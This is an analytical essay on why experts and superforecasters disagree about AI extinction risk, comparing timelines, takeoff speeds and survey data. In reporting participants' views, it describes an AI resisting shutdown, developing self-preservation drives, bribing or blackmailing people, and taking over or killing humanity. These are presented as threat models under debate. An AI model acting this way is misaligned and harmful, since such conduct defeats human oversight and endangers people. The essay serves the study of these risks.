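|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls by more than half | 5% | 1% |
| Very bad lives through deliberate misuse | 2% | 4% |
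| Very bad lives without people intending it | 1% | 2.5% |

The two groups' estimates of the chance that AI itself will cause extinction differ by a factor of hundreds. For the three outcomes that people survive, the medians sum to 8% for the concerned group and 7.5% for the sceptics. The sceptics are more worried than the concerned group about people living very bad lives. Most of the sceptics' 7.6% risk comes from futures such as a global surveillance state, while most of the concerned group's risk comes from extinction.

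So the two groups moved closer together on the wider question partly because each side could count the outcomes it feared. A concerned participant and a sceptic could both say there's a serious chance of AI going very badly while thinking of different events. The difference affects which safeguards would help, since one against governments misusing AI for surveillance might do little to stop an AI trying to kill everyone.

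### A real difference about time

All 22 people saw the same periods and written definitions, so the difference in timing can't have come from one side thinking of the next decade and the other of the century, as Anna and Ben did. Chalmers's test leads to the same conclusion, because even if you ban the phrase "AI risk", the two groups still disagree about when one of the six things will happen. They disagree about the sentence "one of these six things will happen before 2100" and, in the opposite direction, about "one of them will happen between 2100 and 2200".

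Leaving out the dates would have hidden this disagreement. If the organisers had asked only about the next thousand years, the groups would have said 40% and 30%, and readers might have concluded that they mostly agreed. Anna and Ben, by contrast, seem to disagree because they left out the dates.

Their agreement about powerful AI is less secure. A concerned participant who gives it 88% by 2100 may be picturing a system that can do nearly everything, including its own research. Several of the sceptics stressed the remaining 5% of areas and pointed out that the definition covers only thinking, not physical work. The two sides could be agreeing partly on wording while imagining quite different machines. If so, some of the 405 years between 2045 and 2450 is time spent waiting for the kind of AI that the concerned group already has in mind.

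Displacing humans as the main force in the world is also not necessarily a catastrophe, and some participants said they didn't see it as one. We therefore can't infer from the two dates when each side expects disaster. But the dates fit the answers about the six bad outcomes, where the concerned group put most of its risk before 2100 and the sceptics put most of theirs after.

### Why do the sceptics expect such slow change?

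The median sceptic thinks powerful AI will very probably exist by 2100 but won't displace humanity for another 350 years. The Forecasting Research Institute listed the reason for this delay as an open question when it announced the results. Its researchers have a partial answer, based on the sceptics' written explanations and three follow-up calls.

Some of the sceptics' reasons are about what AI will be able to do. They expect a "long tail" of important tasks that still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, which could handle most driving long before they could handle all of it. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is often easier for machines than the physical skills people take for granted. An AI that can't build, carry or repair things will have difficulty controlling physical resources. Two sceptics expected AI to gain only a limited amount from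 reading text, and said they would change their views if it could learn from sensory data as people do.

Other reasons are about how slowly people adopt technology that already works. A sceptic called Ash argued that people take longer than forecasters expect to adopt completely new technology and that anything an AI invents will take time to build and distribute. Blake added that old technologies often stay in use longer than predicted because people like them or still find them useful. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would exist but not be in wide use, because of its cost, a coordinated decision or something else. The median concerned participant gave this a 4% chance.

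James, another sceptic, thought that AI smarter than humans would take longer to develop than people think, that it would take more time to become misaligned, and that it would then take a long time to kill everyone. He said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. This is the study's best evidence that a longer period would also have narrowed the gap on extinction, though it is only one person's remark and he didn't give a number.

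A sceptic called Kim argued against the idea that AI will speed up its own development until growth runs away. Kim pointed out that books made it easier to write and print more books, and trucks carry truck parts, but neither led to runaway growth. Kim also doubted that AI was held back by a shortage of clever people, since companies could already hire far more of them by paying for them. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that good human researchers are scarce and slow to train, while an AI that did their job could be copied cheaply and immediately. Kim had already conceded that the argument changes if AI systems become more cost-effective than human researchers, so this part of the dispute is about something we can measure.

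The concerned group also answered the point about physical skills. Quentin argued that an AI wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or do enough damage through computer systems alone.

The sceptics expected slow change in good outcomes as well as bad ones. The median concerned participant gave a 38% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would be in use and people in the median country would rate their lives above 8 out of 10. The median sceptic gave this 13.5%, and thought a score between 4 and 8 almost twice as likely. The groups were even further apart on economic growth. The concerned participants gave between a 15% and 75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The sceptics gave between 0.1% and 11%, so the two ranges didn't overlap. These answers make it unlikely that the sceptics expected slow change simply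 because they didn't want to think about disaster.

It's less clear what rapid growth would mean for the risk. Ten of the 22 participants said it would make an existential catastrophe by 2100 more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some saw growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Others thought people could get that much growth from AI only if they had learned to control it. So even if everyone agreed that the economy will change quickly, they might still disagree about the danger.

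The sceptics made these arguments just after the release of GPT-4, and some have held up better than others. Gus thought that recent improvements were confined to particular domains and that AI would need new conceptual breakthroughs. AI's gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 makes it harder to believe that it is far from matching people at difficult reasoning. But the sceptics had given AI a better chance than the concerned group did of solving a famous open problem by 2030, and we can learn very little from success in mathematics about robots, or about how quickly hospitals, factories and governments will hand over control. The arguments about adoption are stronger, though they explain a delay of decades much better than one of 350 years.

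These reasons rest on different starting assumptions. The sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for a very long time. The concerned group starts from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals on most continents, when more intelligent humans arrived. Teshi, a concerned participant, said that sceptics therefore multiply the probabilities of all the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, which gives a low risk, while concerned participants consider all the things that must go right for it to survive, which gives a low chance of survival and so a high risk.

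On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that the concerned side relies on long theoretical arguments because it is predicting a break with the past, while sceptics can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this argument isn't good enough. The challenge is reasonable, but most of those forecasters earned their records on questions about the next year or two. Nobody has a record of forecasting the year 2100, let alone 2450, and Gus himself called long-term forecasts of this kind "very unreliable".

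Slow change also can't be the sceptics' only reason for giving such a low risk. They doubt that a highly capable AI would want to kill everyone, so agreeing on when it will arrive wouldn't settle their disagreement with the concerned participants. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at about 15%, and thought that some other sceptics would find even that too high. Many of the concerned participants thought that an advanced AI would very probably develop goals that led it to kill people, either as an aim or as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else.

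## How much disagreement would remain if everyone agreed on when advanced AI arrives?

The 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of how much agreement on a date would settle, because its participants also forecast when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians as 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, and the experts' as 46% and 87%. Dividing each group's extinction risk by its chance of AGI gives an approximate conditional risk:

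| | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Implied conditional risk, 2050 | 0.15% | 2.4% | 16 |
| AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 1.2 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Implied conditional risk, 2100 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 7 |

If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' probabilities of AGI but kept their own estimates of the risk if AGI arrives, the ratio between the two groups' overall risk estimates would have fallen from 37 to 16 for 2050, but only from 8 to 7 for 2100. On a logarithmic scale, disagreement about the arrival date accounts for about 22% of the gap for 2050 and 7% of the gap for 2100. When both groups were told to assume AGI by 2070 in the follow-up survey, the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

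A weakness of this calculation is that its two-part formula treats harm as immediate. If the superforecasters expect AGI in 2045 and serious danger in 2145, the formula counts the hundred-year delay as a low conditional risk. Some of the apparent disagreement about danger could therefore be disagreement about timing.

### The case that it is still about time

Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecaster, thinks most of the dispute now lies here. In *Not all short timelines are created equal* (2026), published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she recalls that people used to argue about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century. Today even people fairly relaxed about the risk often expect AGI in five or ten years, or think it arrived two months ago. She suspects that many of them expect AGI very soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the physical world.

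The classic measure of takeoff speed is the time from AGI to superintelligence, but Cotra finds both terms too vague for this and proposes looking at physical technology instead. The proposed measure supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in batteries, materials, robotics, spacecraft and similar fields. It is the number of years of progress those fields would then make in each calendar year, at their average pace over the last twenty years.

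Cotra describes three views of AI takeoff. On the fast view, AI that automates its own research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes. It then produces in months, weeks or days what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but only once machines can do the physical work behind it, such as making chips. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. On the third view, which she attributes to most sceptics, there is no takeoff. AI makes research modestly faster, or merely keeps it from slowing down.

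Much depends on the speed of technological progress. If it stays constant at v years of progress per calendar year, a lead of L calendar years is worth v × L years of technology, and a century of progress takes 100/v calendar years.

| Years of progress per calendar year | Worth of a six-month lead | Time taken by a century of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 100 years |
| 3 | 18 months | 33 years |
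| 10 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 100 | 50 years | 1 year |
| 400 | 200 years | 3 months |

The middle column is relevant to military advantage. Cotra argues that the first country to develop AGI could probably impose its will on everyone else if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons. Such a lead would require a speed of around 400. At a speed of 3, the leading country would have somewhat better weapons than its rivals, as leading countries usually do.

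The last column is relevant to whether someone would support slowing AI down. Cotra would gladly slow AI to get a year or two with the technology of 2100 before having to deal with the technology of 2200. Someone who expects a speed of 1 thinks we will get the full hundred years anyway, so they have little reason to support a slowdown even if they expect AGI next spring.

Suppose that a hostile AI could kill everyone only with technology fifty years ahead of ours, and that AGI arrives in 2030. The danger begins in 2035 at a speed of 10, meaning ten years of progress per calendar year, and in 2080 at a speed of 1. Two people who assumed these different speeds would disagree completely about the risk by 2050, even if they agreed about the arrival date and what the AI would eventually do. They might still agree about the risk by 2100. In Cotra's more extreme example, AI systems could drive us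 extinct soon after they arrived if they could easily create a plague that wiped us out and build tiny self-replicating computers to run on without us.

She offers no survey to show that sceptics think this way, but there is good evidence that many economists do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. When asked to assume rapid progress, with AI doing years of research in months or even days by 2030, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% without that assumption. The superforecasters expected 4% and the AI experts 5.3%.

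The economists forecast total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and capital can't explain. It grew by about 0.97% a year in the period up to 2025, and they expected it to grow by 2.5% a year by 2050 in the rapid scenario. In Cotra's units, that is roughly 2.6 years of progress per calendar year, though progress in Cotra's fields could be faster because the measure also covers industries such as restaurants. The economists' most common reason for not expecting faster growth was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population.

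### Time, or what intelligence can do?

Someone who expects no takeoff might believe that experiments, factories and regulators take time however clever the researcher is, so the transformation will come, but late. Or they might believe that extra intelligence soon stops helping, and that some of the feats in Cotra's examples are impossible at any date. The first belief is about timing, so it affects a risk estimate less as the time horizon gets longer, while the second lowers the estimate for every horizon.

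"Takeoff" can refer to two processes. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* separates capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI's abilities improve around AGI) from impact takeoff (how quickly AI's effect on some part of the world grows). Deployment decisions and bottlenecks affect impact takeoff much more. Someone could accept that AI will go from matching an average scientist to surpassing every scientist in a year and still expect hospitals to look much the same ten years later.

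A small pilot survey comes close to testing how much people would still disagree if they agreed on when advanced AI arrives. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold before 2029. The experts gave it a 20% chance and the superforecasters 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, they nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%.

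The experts and superforecasters disagreed about what would follow. METR also asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Telling both groups to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained.

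The energy questions support Cotra's account, because energy use can't double in a year unless the physical world changes very fast. The disaster question doesn't fit it as well. COVID-19 happened at the ordinary pace of progress, so a disaster of that size doesn't require any particular takeoff speed. The superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers, which could be about time or the limits of intelligence, but they also cited human intervention, which is about whether people would notice the problem and stop it.

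These figures are only suggestive, because they come from 18 people, some of whom differed by several orders of magnitude. The participants may also have interpreted the condition differently. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. Cotra similarly thinks that people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately use the word to mean a milder kind of AI, which makes their expected takeoff look longer than it is.

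The thousand-year survey fits Cotra's description, since its sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but didn't expect it to displace humans until 2450. It doesn't show that those sceptics would accept a high risk of extinction once the change came. Cotra's argument works best for horizons of ten to thirty years, where a delay after AGI can push nearly all of the risk past the horizon. For a 2100 horizon, a sceptic has to expect a very slow takeoff or have some other reason not to worry.

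### People who already share a date

In the expert panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. AGI here means a commercially available system that beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

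The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening this century. Assuming it does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The often-quoted date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% closer to 2057.

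The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI 14 years later than the median expert did, but now expects it three years earlier than the median expert. The two groups gave nearly the same forecasts of AI's importance by 2040, measured on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, and superforecasters gave about 65%.

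If the old gap was mostly about timing, the two groups should now give similar estimates of extinction risk. If the superforecasters' estimates are still several times lower, timing can't be the reason. A fair test would need both groups' answers from the same survey wave.

People who work on existential risk agree more closely about dates. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders and thinkers in that field gave their median date for AGI, defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. They also estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

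| | Even chance of AGI by | Risk before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2033 | 25% |
| Mean | 2034 | 34% |
| Middle half of respondents | 2031–2036 | 14–50% |
| Full range | 2027–2045 | 5–95% |

The middle half of the dates fall within five years of each other, but the risks differ by a factor of more than three. Nine of the 59 put the risk at 70% or higher.

People who expected advanced AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. If the relationship is linear, moving everyone to the same date would reduce the standard deviation of their risk estimates from 24.2 percentage points to 23.4. In a group of this size, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about one time in eighteen. The true correlation could also be as strong as −0.48, in which case dates would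 account for 23% of the variation.

There are two reasons not to conclude that dates hardly matter. First, these people's dates vary too little to explain much. The correlation would probably be stronger if the group included someone who expects AGI in 2150. Second, the question's horizon is 2100. AGI would come long before then whether it arrived in 2030 or 2045, so under the two-part formula the date should make little difference to the answers. If the organisers had asked about the risk before 2035, the same 59 people would probably have produced a much stronger correlation.

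Some of the spread also comes from respondents using terms differently. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. A third expected competition between companies and countries to produce superintelligence, and couldn't see how people would keep control of something so much more capable.

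The dates mattered more for what these people wanted done. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. A commenter pointed out that they all belong to a small community that invites people partly because they already take the risk seriously. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how much outsiders would disagree.

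### Goals, off switches and what people would do

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what the remaining disagreement is about. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part, mostly academics. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

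| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
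| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it won't have goals of its own, that we can switch it off, and that the risks are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and think researchers should worry about catastrophes.

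The safety researchers and the academics disagree most about whether the risks are overstated and whether we could turn the AI off, and least about whether AI will try to preserve itself. So the main disagreement may be about whether people could stop AI, more than about what goals it will have. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

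The groups also differ by 1.3 points on the statement about how far away AGI is, and Field found that answers to it correlate with answers to many of the others. This statement is hard to interpret because it combines a date with a judgement about what deserves worry. Field also asked when people wanted AGI, not when they expected it, and didn't ask for probabilities of catastrophe. The survey therefore can't show how much people who expect AGI at the same time disagree. It does show that they would still have plenty to disagree about, since an earlier date is no reason to think that an off switch will stop working.

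Field thinks that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Among participants who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the causation could easily run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also had participants read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or other technology, and their views barely changed. This is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the argument.

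### What happens when economists assume the same progress?

Karger and colleagues' scenarios all describe AI in 2030, so they come close to making everyone agree on a date. The paper uses them to test economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 claim that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion.

They first fitted a distribution to each economist's forecasts, then pooled the distributions and split the total variance into four parts. For US economic growth in 2030, the parts are:

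| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists disagreeing about growth within the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists disagreeing about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement between people. Together they make up 16.4% of the variance, and 98% of that is disagreement about the effects of AI given a level of progress. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about effects rises to 39.7% of the variance, while disagreement about progress is 0.2%. The AI experts' forecasts follow the same pattern. By far the largest part of the variance is usually forecasters' uncertainty about their own answers, which is high for most of them.

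The 0.3% needs some care. If p is an economist's probability of rapid progress, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the group's average growth forecasts with and without it, the fourth row comes from

Var(p) × (μ₁ − μ₀)²

Disagreement about progress therefore contributes little to overall disagreement when people expect progress to have small effects. These economists expected rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth in 2030. If they had expected it to add ten, and nothing else had changed, the same disagreement about p would have contributed a hundred times as much, and more than their disagreement about effects.

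The paper's appendix gives an invented example with this result. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Disagreement about progress then accounts for 11% of the total variance, and disagreement about effects accounts for 3.1%. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect AI to transform the economy but wrong about these economists.

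The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, where the economists disagreed most about progress. The middle half of them put the probability of slow progress anywhere from 17% to 60%. But growth differs by only about 0.6 points between the two scenarios, so by a rough calculation, separating them would add one or two percentage points to the 0.3%, leaving it far below 16.1%.

Karger and colleagues point out that two people could accept the same scenario but picture different AI, for example with better or worse robots. Some of their disagreement about AI's effects would then be about its progress. Karger and colleagues think this made little difference, because the forecasters' written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same direction. They also think that showing people historical data may have brought their forecasts closer to past trends, and that the sample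 may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations.

The percentages for economic growth don't carry over to extinction, but the formula suggests why the two sides might disagree about what the dispute is about. Someone who thinks AGI would probably kill us sees a much higher risk this century if it comes in 2030 than if it comes in 2130, while someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand either way sees little point in arguing about the date.

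### A later arrival may be a safer one

Agreeing on a date could also bring people's conditional risks closer together, if those risks depend on when AGI arrives. If c(s) is the risk given that AGI arrives at time s, and harm is immediate, the two-part formula becomes

P(T) = ∫₀ᵀ a(s) × c(s) ds

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that the risk of AI takeover is probably lower in the later worlds, partly because more people and money will have gone into safety. The effective altruism community, which funds a lot of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. Another reason is that science, security and philosophy will have had longer to produce something useful.

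Takeoff is also likely to be slower if it starts later. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Forethought expects software, the quickest of these, to be automated first, so an early takeoff would rely mostly on software. Speed matters for safety because many safety plans use weaker, trusted AI to monitor and train stronger AI, which works less well when each system is far ahead of the last. Conversely, Cotra notes that people who expect a slow takeoff should probably also expect a later start. It is therefore slightly artificial to fix the arrival date and vary only the speed.

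The panel's ninth wave suggests that experts think an early arrival is more dangerous, since the median expert's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times higher with rapid progress to 2030 than with slow progress. Slow progress to 2030 still leaves seventy years for AGI to arrive by 2100. If AGI were equally dangerous whenever it arrived, the chance of AGI by 2100 would have to be only about a fifth as high after slow progress as after rapid progress. That is hard to reconcile with the panel's overall estimate of an 80% chance of AGI.

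The effect probably isn't strong enough to explain why experts and superforecasters differed so much in 2022. Their expected dates for advanced AI were 14 years apart. If both groups assumed the same c(s), the risk would have to fall by 13% a year, halving about every five years, to produce their sevenfold difference in conditional risk for 2100. If it fell by one percentage point a year, as McAleese guesses, it would go from 26% in 2046 to 12% in 2060, roughly a factor of two. That would explain about 40% of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

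The summit survey gives a similar slope. If the respondents' AGI dates have a standard deviation of about four years, as the middle half of those dates suggests, a correlation of −0.25 means that each later year is associated with a risk estimate about 1.5 points lower. Temperament may explain some of this, since a person who is gloomy about AI might give both an early date and a high risk.

There are also arguments that AGI would be safer if it came sooner. Forethought's best one is that today's methods may be unusually safe, because current AI learns from human writing and so understands human values well. An AI trained from scratch to win strategy games would be much harder to teach, and a later AGI is more likely to come from some new method. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that only a handful of companies lead the field now, so they can more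 easily coordinate and go slowly. It accepts that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be even better, but argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if it begins soon.

The answer also depends on which catastrophe you mean. Forethought gives two sets of guesses for the chance that fewer than twenty people end up controlling nearly all of the world's resources, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. If AI research is automated by 2027, one set puts the chance at 24% and the other at about 20%. The guesses fall to 20% and 13.5% for 2035, then rise to 25% and 20% for 2045. The risk falls at first because a slower takeoff makes coups harder. It then rises because China becomes more likely to lead, and both sets put the danger of concentrated power much higher there. Forethought warns that its overall comparison of the three dates could have come out differently on another day. Still, someone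 who mainly fears a small group seizing control has less reason to hope for a long delay than someone who mainly fears AI takeover.

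## Is a distant danger a reason to wait?

In Field's survey, 42% of participants agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. That view combines a forecast of when AGI will arrive with a rule that people can leave a problem that far off until later. People usually argue about the forecast and leave the rule unstated, but a disagreement about the rule is about priorities and would remain even if they agreed on dates.

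### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known version of this argument comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said Mars might be so crowded and polluted in hundreds of years that people were dying there, but working on that now wouldn't be productive. AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, which was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

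When the interviewer asked about the next 40 years, Ng gave no probability. He said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and pointed out that translation programs had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people.

The comparison changed as it spread, and the reason to wait is different in each version. In 2015, the reason was that nobody yet knew how to do useful work. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes Ng as adding that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out", which is a claim about how long the work will take. In a talk, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, made the comparison with disrupting the space programme to prevent overpopulation on Mars. He credited this to Ng too, but here the reason to wait is the disruption that acting early would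 cause.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the right time to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Russell also thought the comparison with Mars was misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments already put huge resources into making AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

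The asteroid analogy is a good answer to "plenty of time", but a weaker one to Ng's original complaint. Engineers who know an asteroid's path know what they have to deflect, whereas nobody in 2015 knew what advanced AI would look like, so early work could easily have been wasted. Russell replies that we already know the basic flaw. AI developers give a machine a fixed objective, they can't specify it completely, and a capable enough machine will pursue it at the expense of whatever they left out. If he is right, researchers can work on the flaw before they know the final design.

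The two men were also forecasting different things. Ng was talking about AI turning evil, which he connected with sentience, while Russell was describing a machine that could be dangerous without malice or consciousness. Someone could accept Ng's "hundreds of years" for sentient AI and still expect Russell's problem much sooner.

### "Beyond the foreseeable horizon"

In March 2016 AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, sent 193 of its fellows a one-question poll on Etzioni's behalf. It asked when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the options and the results from the 80 fellows who replied:

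| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, Etzioni combined the answers "more than 25 years" and "never" and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He gave no reason for putting the horizon at 25 years.

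*Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, answered Etzioni in the same magazine, MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, if "more than 25 years" were added to "10–25 years" instead. The poll hadn't asked whether AI was a threat. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" and found his answer used as evidence that he wasn't worried. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

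Dafoe and Russell have the stronger argument, because the poll can't support a conclusion about danger without a rule about which dates matter. The poll is weak evidence even about dates, because "More than 25 years" has no upper limit. That category included both Russell and a fellow who commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never."

In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He didn't address the comparison with climate change.

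### How early is early enough?

People can expect human-level AI to arrive late and still favor working on its safety now. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) called for more safety research, although its writers expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They didn't think it likely within two decades, but they thought making it safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination.

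The arrival curve A(T) makes this lead-time argument precise. Safety work that takes L years and starts s years from now will finish too late if AI arrives before year s + L. The chance of that is A(s + L).

Suppose the work takes 15 years and the median arrival date is 40 years away. It is tempting to subtract one from the other and start in 25 years. But the work would then finish in year 40, and by the definition of a median there is an even chance that AI would have arrived first. How much an earlier start helps depends on the rest of the curve. Here are three people who all give a median of 40 years:

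| Start of work | Finish | Chance of being late: confident forecast | Chance of being late: broad forecast | Chance of being late: constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 15 | Under 0.01% | 11% | 23% |
| In 10 years | Year 25 | 0.1% | 28% | 35% |
| In 25 years | Year 40 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The confident forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. The broad one is a skewed (lognormal) curve that puts 80% of the probability between about 14 and 112 years. The constant hazard rate is about 1.7% a year.

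Someone with the confident forecast can wait ten years at almost no risk. For someone with the broad forecast, starting today already carries an 11% chance of being late, and waiting ten years raises it to 28%. The decision to wait therefore depends more on the early tail of the distribution than on its median. Etzioni's poll couldn't have detected that tail, because a fellow with the broad forecast would have ticked "more than 25 years" while still putting the chance of superintelligence within 25 years at 28%.

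The case for starting now also depends on how much finishing late would raise the risk. If finishing on time would halve a conditional risk of 20%, then under the broad forecast a ten-year delay adds about 1.7 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. With Finn's conditional risk of 0.2%, the same delay adds 0.017 points. Finn could accept every step of the lead-time argument and still have more valuable work to do.

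The 15-year figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. But that uncertainty usually isn't a reason to worry less. If the work is equally likely to take 5 years or 25, the average is still 15, yet under the broad forecast the chance of being late rises from 11% to 14%, even if work starts immediately. The calculation does exaggerate the harm of being late, because it counts unfinished work as worthless, when ten years of a fifteen-year programme would probably do some good.

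A more serious objection is that people who wait can watch for signs that AGI is close and start work then. The Effective Altruism Forum post *new article from oren etzioni* summarises the signs Etzioni later proposed, which include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human. These are a big improvement on "the foreseeable horizon" because they make clear what would count as a reason to start. But waiting for them works only if they appear early enough for the work to be finished before AGI arrives, and Etzioni accepted that passing the full Turing test would come too late. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, and language models easily solve the sentence puzzles he had in mind as limited Turing tests, so some of the signs on his list have already appeared.

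A breakthrough can also come with little warning. Dafoe and Russell recall that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One example can't show how often experts are wrong in this way, and the bomb still came years after Szilard's idea.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

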